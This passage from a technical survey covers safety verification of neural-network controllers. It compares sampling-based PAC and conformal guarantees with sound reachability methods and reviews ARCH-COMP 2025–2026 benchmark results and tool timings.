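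In *Invariant Set Estimation for Piecewise Affine Dynamical Systems*, Samanipour and Poonawala (2024) also take the closed loop as given, as a ReLU network or another piecewise-affine map. They use linear optimisation over the corners of the pieces to look for a piecewise-affine barrier function, and choose the one with the largest invariant set. If none exists on the current pieces, they divide the pieces further and try again.

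*Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) tests whether some permitted control input keeps the state in the set. Passing this test does not show that a given network chooses such an input. In the one-dimensional example, inputs between −1 and 1 can keep every state in [−2, 2] inside that interval, but the state can leave it if the controller always outputs zero. Control Lyapunov functions have the same limitation.

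For a finished controller, a reachability tool can cover the first part of the motion, and once its enclosure lies inside an invariant set, the guarantee extends to all later times. The enclosure need not return to the initial set, but it must be small enough to fit inside the invariant set. To use the two-vehicle set that took 0.38 seconds to verify, the tool would have to follow the leader around the obstacles and finish with an enclosure no more than 0.12 wide in each of its positions and velocities.

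## What do sampling-based guarantees offer where sound bounds fail?

The proofs described so far need equations for the whole loop and bounds tight enough to determine whether it is safe, but simulation needs neither. Safe simulations limit how common unsafe starting states can be, although they cannot prove that the loop is safe. Sampling-based methods make this limit precise with a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, which has the form "with confidence 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of trajectories leave this set". *pacSTL* (2025) applies this guarantee to a whole tube, which is a sequence of sets, one for each time step.

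### Counting trajectories

The engineer first chooses a probability distribution for the initial states and disturbances, such as a uniform one over the initial box, and fixes a tube before drawing any test data. Suppose that N independent random trajectories then all stay inside the tube. If more than a fraction ε of trajectories left it, each random one would stay inside with a probability below 1 − ε, and all N would do so with a probability below (1 − ε)^N. The risk of such a misleading sample is therefore at most β if

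(1 − ε)^N ≤ β.

For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, N = 1,375 is enough.

The formula does not depend on the number of state variables or the horizon. A trajectory with 12 variables and 5,000 steps counts as one sample, which either stays inside throughout or does not. The method does not compute each step's set from the previous one, so over-approximation error does not accumulate. The same number of samples works for any yes-or-no property. If 1,375 random runs all reach their goal, then with the same confidence at most 1% of runs miss it.

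Extra confidence takes little work, because N grows only with the logarithm of 1/β. Lowering β to 10⁻¹² doubles N to 2,750, but lowering ε to 0.001 instead multiplies the original N by ten, to 13,809. The test can also allow for failures. For example, an engineer who plans for 1,661 trajectories can accept one failure and still make the original claim.

### When the same data shape the set

The calculation is invalid if the engineer draws the tube around the same trajectories used to test it. For example, a tube made up of only the 1,375 sampled trajectories contains all of them, but almost every new trajectory would leave it.

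Scenario optimisation corrects for this by counting the fitted numbers. It finds the smallest set in a chosen family that contains all N samples. If the family has d adjustable numbers and the problem is convex, the condition becomes

C(N, 0)·(1 − ε)^N + C(N, 1)·ε·(1 − ε)^(N−1) + … ≤ β,

with d terms on the left. A tube of fixed shape and adjustable size has d = 1, which gives the earlier condition, so 1,375 trajectories still suffice. An interval with two free ends has d = 2 and needs 1,661. For larger d, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, use a simpler but stricter condition, N ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/β) + d). Fitting a separate box at each of 50 steps for a loop with four state variables means choosing 400 limits, which by this rule takes about 83,000 trajectories. With twelve variables it takes about 243,000. Dimension and horizon matter again, but the growth is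 linear rather than exponential.

The holdout method avoids this problem by fitting the set to one batch of samples and testing it on another. In *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025) divided 3,000 simulated states between the two tasks, with β = 10⁻⁹. For the Duffing oscillator, a two-variable system that can behave chaotically, an even split gave ε = 0.018. For a quadrotor with six state variables, 1,000 samples for fitting and 2,000 for testing gave ε = 0.019. An older method, which repeats the fit with each sample left out in turn, gave 0.035 for the oscillator in 22 minutes and 0.051 for the quadrotor in 5.5 hours. The holdout method took less than a minute. Neither system contains a neural network, but the method uses only trajectories, so a network would not change the calculation.

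Those figures apply to the state at a single instant. When the researchers fitted a tube to a simple linear system with two variables, 138 of 1,500 test trajectories left it at some moment, which gave ε = 0.144. A trajectory has many chances to leave a tube, so many trajectories can still leave over the horizon even if the tube fits closely at every instant.

### Conformal prediction over whole trajectories

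Conformal prediction adjusts the size of a set instead of testing a fixed one. The engineer gives each of K fresh calibration trajectories a score, such as its largest distance from a predicted path. The engineer then sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at rank (K + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the limit. The next trajectory stays within this limit with probability at least 1 − α.

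That probability is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. With K = 99 and α = 0.01, the limit is the largest score, and the chance that more than 1% of trajectories exceed it is 37%. In the 1,375-trajectory test, the corresponding risk was one in a million.

Conformal prediction can also give the stronger guarantee, but it needs more data. In *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) needed 72,347 calibration samples to keep coverage within half a percentage point of 95%, with β = 10⁻⁹. With that much data, conformal prediction and scenario optimisation gave almost the same set. With 1,047 samples, the conformal method removed 3.2 units from the volume of an ellipsoid that already contained nearly all the states, while the scenario method removed 0.2. Dietrich et al. recommend the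 holdout method or scenario optimisation for PAC guarantees, and conformal prediction mainly for repairing a poor initial set.

The score has to cover the whole trajectory. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) explains that separate limits for each step are not enough, because prediction errors at different steps can be correlated in any way. Adding up the failure probabilities gives a valid but loose bound. With 50 steps at 99% each, it guarantees only 50% for the trajectory, and raising that to 99% takes at least 4,999 calibration trajectories. If the score is the largest error over all steps, 99 calibration trajectories are enough for the same average guarantee.

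Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2025), in *PCA-DDReach*, combine such a score with a sound analysis of learned models:

1. They train small ReLU networks that predict the state at a given step directly from the initial state, so no prediction error passes from one step to the next.
2. The tool NNV encloses each network's outputs over the whole initial set.
3. Fresh trajectories show how far the predictions are from the simulated states. The largest scaled error over all steps and variables is the trajectory's score.
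4. The method widens every enclosure by the conformal limit on that error.

The added boxes are aligned with the main directions in which the errors vary, much as Lohner's method rotates its axes to fit the set. For the longer horizons, the researchers trained a network for every tenth step and interpolated between them.

| System (state variables) | Steps covered | Calibration trajectories | Guaranteed level |
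|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering quadcopter (12) | 100 | 20,000 | 99.99% |
| Quadcopter with a sequence of goals (12) | 500 to 5,000 | 20,000 | 99.99% |
| Powertrain (27) | 4,000 | 10,000 | 95%, despite a limited change in the noise |

The levels are averages that follow from the theory, not measured shares of trajectories. With 20,000 calibration trajectories, the limit for 99.99% is the largest error observed, and there is about a 14% chance that more than 0.01% of trajectories have errors above it. Lowering this chance to one in a million would take about 138,000 calibration trajectories.

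### Padding the sampled states

Another approach aims to enclose every reachable state, and only the choice of samples is random. *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis* (2020) takes the convex hull of the sampled states, which is the smallest convex set that contains them. This hull cannot extend beyond the convex hull of the true reachable set, so it usually misses some reachable states. *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* (Lew, Janson and colleagues, 2021) pads the hull and calculates how many samples are enough for it to enclose every reachable state.

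Suppose the initial set is a square with sides of 0.5, the padding is 0.02, and end states are never farther apart than their initial states, so the Lipschitz constant L is 1. A hundred discs of radius 0.01 cover the edge of the square. If every disc contains a sample, every state on the edge is within 0.02 of a sample, and its end state is within 0.02 of that sample's end state. A random point on the edge lands in a given disc with a probability of at least 1%, so the chance that some disc stays empty after M samples is at most 100 × 0.99^M, which is 10⁻⁴ for M = 1,375. Lew and colleagues give 1,400 samples for the same padding, constant and probability in their experiment, a neural loop with two state variables over nine steps. Their sets were tighter than Reach-LP's, even when Reach-LP split the initial set into 16 cells, and Reach-LP's sets became looser over time.

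This guarantee depends on a known Lipschitz constant L. If L were 10, the discs would have to be ten times smaller, and the example would need about 16,000 samples. In six dimensions, the same change would multiply the number of pieces on the boundary by 100,000. L can also grow exponentially with the number of steps.

Sampling only the edge also assumes that the extreme end states come from points on the edge. The earlier single-neuron loop, which maps x to 1 − 2|x|, sends both ends of [−1, 1] to −1 but sends 0 to 1. For such a loop, the samples must cover the interior too.

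### Learned Hamilton-Jacobi value functions

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the states from which the best possible controller can still avoid the unsafe set. Its value function V(x, t) is the smallest safety margin along the best trajectory from state x at time t, so a positive value means the system can stay safe. The function solves a partial differential equation, and the usual solvers need a grid over the state space, which becomes impractical beyond about five variables. DeepReach, a method by Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin, instead trains a neural network to satisfy the equation. The slope of the learned function also gives a controller that steers towards higher values.

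Training leaves errors in the learned value function, so some states with a positive value may be unsafe. In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) draw random states from the region where the learned value exceeds a chosen level, simulate the learned controller from each and count the failures. In a collision-avoidance problem with three vehicles and nine state variables, accepting some failures raised the certified volume from 0.56 to 0.81 but lowered the guaranteed share of safe states from 99.999% to 99.974%. Lin and Bansal call this decrease small, but the permitted share of unsafe states rose 26-fold, from 0.001% to 0.026%.

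Their paper also contains a conformal version of the test. In 2026, Dietrich and colleagues pointed out that this version sets the error rate α after counting the failures, although the theorem requires α to be fixed in advance. A valid correction makes the bound somewhat weaker. In their own example with 1,500 samples, the holdout method gave 2.3% and the corrected conformal method gave 2.8%.

Smith and colleagues run a local check during simulated drone races with twelve state variables. The method places a ball of states at the edge of a region it has already certified and simulates runs from random states in the ball. If any runs fail, it shrinks the ball to exclude their starting states and tries again with fresh samples. The theorem applies to the last batch, in which every run succeeds, and the researchers leave a guarantee for the whole procedure to future work. Since each batch is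 new, multiplying β by the maximum number of rounds would account for the repeated attempts.

A sound check of a learned value function would have to bound its errors at every state and time, which requires the same kind of search as for a neural Lyapunov function. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) solves the Hamilton-Jacobi equation on a grid instead of learning the value function. The controller is fixed, and its state estimates contain bounded errors. At each state, a network verifier bounds the possible control inputs, and the solver assumes the worst of them. This keeps the relation between state and control, and no enclosure passes from step to step. However, the grid restricts the method to few variables (the paper's aircraft taxiing example has three), and the result depends on the accuracy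 of the grid solution.

### What a small probability can hide

A controller with a 1% failure probability can still fail across a large region of initial states. Suppose that the initial states are spread uniformly over a ball of radius 1 and that the failing states fill a smaller ball inside it. In two dimensions, a ball with 1% of the volume has a radius of 0.1, but in twelve dimensions its radius is 0.68. A drone with a twelve-dimensional state can therefore meet a 99% guarantee and still fail from every state in a region about two-thirds as wide as the initial set.

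Dietrich and colleagues (2025) use this geometry to show why extra samples cannot simply remove ε. With only samples and a Lipschitz constant L, limiting the worst violation to γ takes about (L/γ)ⁿ samples in n dimensions. If L/γ is 10, two dimensions need about 100 samples and twelve need about 10¹². An engineer who knows L could just as well place the samples on a regular grid and get a proof that doesn't rely on probability.

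Random disturbances are also much milder than the worst case. Suppose wind can shift a vehicle by up to 1 in either direction at each of 100 steps. A steady wind at full strength moves it by 100. If the simulated gusts are independent and uniform, the largest displacement in 1,375 runs is typically about 20. A tube based on these runs would give no guarantee for the steady wind.

The guarantee also stops holding if the distribution changes, for instance if the real noise is stronger than the simulated noise. Conformal methods can allow for a limited shift. Hashemi and colleagues assume a bound τ on how much the probability of any event involving the error score can differ between simulation and reality, and raise the calibration level by τ. For the powertrain, the real noise had 20% more variance, and they used τ = 4%. The raised level must stay below 100%, so a shift of 4% rules out any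 guarantee of 96% or more. The 99.99% guarantees for the quadcopters could allow for a shift of at most 0.01 percentage points. The engineer also needs evidence from the real system to justify τ.

### The case for sampling

Proponents of sampling reply that a guarantee proved for a model may not hold for the real machine. Dietrich and colleagues point out that conventional guarantees also depend on accurate modelling information. Sampling can use trajectories from a detailed simulator or from the machine itself, without equations. Lew and colleagues add that sampling avoids the looseness that formal methods accumulate over long horizons. If a sound tool returns "unknown", a sampling-based limit of 1% on the failure rate is still useful, provided that the operating conditions resemble those of the test.

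| Question | Sound bounds | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Does any initial state lead to a failure? | Can prove that none does | Can find one, but cannot rule them out without further assumptions |
| How often does a random run fail? | Only if the proof shows "never" | At most a fraction ε, with confidence 1 − β |
| Is the loop safe against an opponent or the worst weather? | Yes, within the stated limits | No, if the test draws the disturbances at random |
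| Is it safe for all time? | Yes, with an invariant set | No, only for the length of the runs |

Hybrid methods use statistics only for the part of the loop that has no reliable model. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) applies conformal prediction to the errors of a perception network, then uses network reachability for the controller and the known dynamics. Suppose calibration bounds a camera's position error by 0.1 throughout at least 99% of trajectories. A sound tool can then treat the error as a disturbance of up to 0.1, and its enclosures hold for all of those trajectories. The enclosures can still loosen with every step, because wrapping and dependency loss still affect the reachability analysis. The calibration runs must use the controller under test, since a different controller would take the vehicle to other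 places, where the camera may make larger errors.

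## How large are the systems that can be verified today?

The widest comparison of sound tools is ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition that has had a category for neural feedback loops since 2019. For the July 2026 edition, Sasaki and colleagues collected results from four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) on 12 benchmarks. Each team chooses its own settings for every benchmark, such as how finely to split the initial set or how many terms a Taylor model keeps. The teams then submit their tools as software packages that run on the same server, as described in *ARCH-COMP26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (Holzinger and Ladner, 2026). The server has 64 processor cores and 995 GB of memory.

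The published times cover only the final run, not the time spent finding settings that work. The organisers do not rank the tools, and they warn that the choice of benchmarks may favour some tools.

### Small controllers

No controller in the competition has more than a thousand neurons, 5 hidden layers, 12 inputs or 9 outputs. Many are much smaller. The cruise controller has five layers of 20 neurons each, and the quadrotor's controller has three hidden layers of 64. One of the largest, the docking spacecraft's controller, has two hidden layers of 256 neurons each and about 68,000 weights and biases.

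Verifiers for single networks are tested on far larger ones. The benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) include classifiers for CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour images with 3,072 numbers each, and VGG-16, an image classifier whose standard version has about 138 million parameters, roughly 2,000 times as many as the docking controller. Entering a benchmark does not mean solving it, and a typical task allows only tiny changes to one image. However, the rules are stricter than ARCH-COMP's. Teams must fix their settings before the organisers publish the final test cases, and a wrong answer loses 15 times as many points as a right one earns.

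Some of the same groups take part in both competitions. CORA entered the CIFAR-100 benchmark, and the group that develops CROWN-Reach also develops α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in 2025. The teams that verify small controllers therefore have software for analysing large networks. The controllers are smaller partly because tasks such as balancing a pendulum do not require millions of parameters. But control loops that steer by camera do need larger networks, and verifying even three control steps at a time took hundreds of GPU-hours.

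### What the tools settled

The 12 benchmarks contain 23 instances because some have several controllers or starting conditions. At least one tool settled 21 of them, with 14 proofs and 7 counterexamples. CROWN-Reach settled all 21 and CORA settled 20. The table shows selected times for the three tools that model the controller as sampled. "Smaller set" means the tool succeeded only after its developers narrowed the initial ranges, and a dash means the team reported no result.

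| Benchmark | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Small car | 4 | 50 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 4 | 20 | 9.0 s | 2.9 s | 66 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 20 | Unknown | 67 s | 825 s |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | Not verified |
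| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | Smaller set, 9.5 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Unknown | – | Smaller set, 7.5 s |
| CartPole | 4 | 500 | Smaller set, 227 s | Unknown | – |

The fourth tool, immrax, assumes continuous feedback and was often faster. It verified cruise control in 0.12 seconds and each of the two TORA reach controllers in 0.04 seconds. Its result for attitude control is unclear because the results table lists a violation but the text reports a proof.

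Some of the settled instances are weak evidence about scale. The airplane has 12 state variables, six of which start anywhere between 0 and 1, but every tool that settled it did so by finding a violation. JuliaReach started at the highest value of every variable and found a violation within seven control periods, without having to enclose the other initial states. The quadrotor is therefore the only system with 12 state variables that any tool proved to meet its specification.

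VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, accounts for 8 of the 23 instances. Its networks give the pilot a new instruction every second for ten seconds, and the pilot can often choose among three accelerations that comply. The specification covers every possible sequence of choices, up to 59,049 in all. To simplify the problem, the tools assume that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration or always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together. Always picking the one that brings them closer may not produce the worst sequence, because each choice also affects later instructions. The three proofs for this benchmark therefore do not cover the full specification.

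### The quadrotor, the spacecraft and the CartPole

The quadrotor has to climb to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay there. The verification tool CORA took 33 seconds to prove that it does. CROWN-Reach took about 100 times as long, and JuliaReach succeeded only when the ranges of initial states were 100 times narrower. CORA's advantage may come from its polynomial zonotopes, which preserve nonlinear relations between the state and the control input, but the tools differ in other ways too.

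The quadrotor is also easier to verify than one might expect of a system with 12 variables, because the specification restricts only the altitude. The enclosure can be loose in the other 11 variables as long as this looseness does not spread to the altitude.

For the docking spacecraft, CORA's enclosure grows very large over time, although simulated trajectories look stable. The plant is linear, so the growth probably comes from bounding the network over a wide initial set, in which each position coordinate ranges from 70 to 106, and from relations among variables that the tool loses between steps. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the growth to the nonlinear speed limit in the specification, but that limit cannot be the cause because it does not affect how the spacecraft moves.

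JuliaReach completed a proof for halved initial velocities, so the nonlinear limit alone does not prevent verification. But halving the velocities both narrowed the initial set and raised the smallest initial margin below the limit from 0.007 to 0.205, so it is unclear which change made the proof possible.

In CartPole, a cart moves along a rail to balance a pole. If the stated latency of 0.02 seconds is the control period, the 10-second run has 500 control steps, ten times as many as any other benchmark. The goal is also unusually narrow. The cart's position and the pole's angle start within ±0.1 and must stay within ±0.001 from the eighth second on, so a proof requires the enclosure to shrink a hundredfold in both variables.

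CORA managed this only with every initial range cut to 40% of its width, which leaves about 2.6% of the original volume. Three of the smaller ranges cover each original range, so 81 of the smaller boxes would cover the full initial set. Verifying them one after another, at 227 seconds each, would take about five hours. However, CORA verified the box at the centre of the set, and boxes near the edge may be harder to verify.

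### Horizon, dimension, network size or initial set?

The competition gives clearer evidence about the width of the initial set than about any other factor. For the quadrotor, the spacecraft and CartPole, a tool that could not prove the full specification succeeded when its developers narrowed the initial ranges and left the plant and controller unchanged. Wider sets are harder to verify partly because more neurons are unstable over them. The small car's initial ranges are at most 0.05 wide, and only 7 of the 500 neurons were unstable in CLIPPER's first analysis of the car's discrete-time version.

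A system's dimension alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. CORA proved the 12-variable quadrotor safe but returned "unknown" for the double pendulum, which has four variables. The double pendulum's equations contain products and quotients of trigonometric functions, and its specification restricts all four variables. CORA stopped after 5.6 seconds, so splitting the initial set more finely might have worked, as it did for CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach. Higher dimension does make a wide initial set harder to handle by splitting, because halving each initial range produces 16 cells for the double pendulum and 64 for the quadrotor.

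The effect of the horizon is harder to isolate. All the tools in the table verified cruise control and the small car over 50 steps in less than 11 seconds, but the double pendulum was much harder to verify over only 20. No benchmark in the competition has a horizon between 50 and 500 steps. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that CartPole's frequent control steps make the enclosures looser, but its narrow goal could be just as important. CORA's partial success shows that 500 steps are possible when the enclosure contracts. Measuring the effect of the horizon would require varying only the number of steps while keeping the loop, the initial set and the accuracy required at the end the same.

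The effect of network size is also hard to separate from other factors. The car's controller has 500 hidden neurons and the spacecraft's has 512, yet three tools verified the car within 11 seconds and none verified the spacecraft. The two systems have different plants, specifications and initial sets. Because all the networks are small, the competition cannot show at what size a controller becomes too large to verify over 50 steps.

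### How much the controller matters

The navigation benchmark comes closest to a controlled test of how training affects verification, because its standard and robust controllers share the same architecture, task and initial set. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the standard controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the robust one, making it about 180 times faster on the robust controller. CROWN-Reach was six times faster on the robust controller than on the standard one. JuliaReach and immrax verified only the robust controller.

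Training thus changed the verification time more than many differences in system size did. But the benchmark contains only one controller of each kind, and the size of the change depends heavily on the tool. The competition also does not compare the two controllers' performance beyond whether they meet the specification. A label like "more robust" can mislead, since the competition's "more robust" double-pendulum controller violates its specification, although that specification sets tighter limits than the one for the "less robust" controller.

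Another approach is to train networks whose bounds are simple to compute. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, build a network as the difference of two parts,

Φ(x) = Φ₊(x) − Φ₋(x),

where neither part ever decreases when an input increases. They ensure this by using only non-negative weights and non-decreasing activation functions within each part. If every input lies between the corresponding entries of l and u, then

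Φ₊(l) − Φ₋(u) ≤ Φ(x) ≤ Φ₊(u) − Φ₋(l).

Computing these bounds takes only two runs of the network, one at each corner of the input box.

The bounds can still be loose, because they come from evaluating the two parts at opposite corners. For example, 1 − |x − 1| rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 2. If the network computes it as min(x, 1) − max(x − 1, 0), the bounds are −1 and 1. If it computes the same function as x − 2·max(x − 1, 0), they are −2 and 2. The researchers prove that the gap between the bounds is at least the function's total variation, which is the total amount it rises and falls. Here the total variation is 2, although the true range has width 1. When a function only rises, its total variation equals the width of its range, so exact bounds are possible.

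Penalizing wide bounds during training helps the network learn a good decomposition. For a model of two connected water tanks, a small penalty reduced the width of the bounds from 1.88 times the sampled range to almost exactly that range, with hardly any loss of accuracy.

Fingerhut and colleagues then applied the tank model repeatedly for up to 40 steps, using each output box as the next input. For comparison, they trained an ordinary network on the same data and enclosed its outputs in zonotopes. With three layers, the zonotopes grew from 1.3 to 4.3 times the size of the sampled set over 33 steps. With eight layers, their median size passed 10⁶ after 11 steps and reached about 10³⁷ after 30, while the sampled set shrank by a factor of more than 10,000. Allowing ten times as many generators made the zonotopes smaller, but they typically reached 100 times the size of the sampled set no later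 than before. The mixed-monotone enclosure stayed close to the sampled set throughout.

This growth comes entirely from the method, but the tanks are an especially favourable case. With a constant inflow, raising the initial level in one tank never lowers a later level in either tank. The trajectories from the lowest and highest corners of the initial box therefore bound all the others, and enclosing the true states in a box at every step does not widen their ranges. For a linear system of this kind, the matrix A has no negative entries, so |A| = A and wrapping cannot make the widths grow faster than the true ones.

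Feedback controllers usually counteract deviations, which introduces negative entries. The experiment also has no controller, because the network predicts the plant's next state. If a tool used the two-run bounds on a controller and passed only the resulting range to the plant, it would lose the relation between state and control input. The two enclosures also belong to different networks, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the architecture from that of the bounding method. On the same single network, the two-run bounds were tighter than CROWN's at eight layers but more than three times as wide at two layers.

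### Progress since 2019

The benchmarks have changed since the first edition, and the competition has run all tools on common hardware only since 2023, so running times from 2019 are not directly comparable with recent ones. Several of the systems are old. TORA and the small car go back to a 2019 paper by Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan, and the pendulums and the airplane date from 2020. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, write that the benchmarks have become steadily more complex as the tools have improved, and they call the 2025 results the best so far. But the only change in the returning tools' verdicts between 2024 and 2025 was that CORA proved one more instance.

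The 2025 and 2026 editions used the same benchmarks and hardware, which allows a direct comparison. The four returning tools reached the same verdict on every instance in both years. A fifth tool, NNV, did not return in 2026, but other tools had also settled every instance that it settled in 2025. The largest changes were in JuliaReach's running times:

| Benchmark | JuliaReach, 2025 | JuliaReach, 2026 |
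|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 2,399 s | 825 s |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 232 s | 66 s |
| Small car | 16.3 s | 7.1 s |
| Single pendulum | 11.1 s | 4.1 s |
| Attitude control | 5.7 s | 7.2 s |
| Navigation, robust controller | 5.2 s | 7.6 s |

The speedups came from rewriting the Taylor-model libraries, partly because changes to the Julia compiler had slowed the old code. Some of the improvement may therefore only recover lost speed. JuliaReach split the initial sets into as many boxes as in 2025, so the new code handled each box faster.

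The lack of new verdicts is only weak evidence that the field has stalled, because the tools had already settled 21 of the 23 instances in 2025. Docking and CartPole were the only instances left that a tool could verify for the first time. Sasaki and colleagues call for larger networks, richer plant dynamics and more demanding specifications in future editions.
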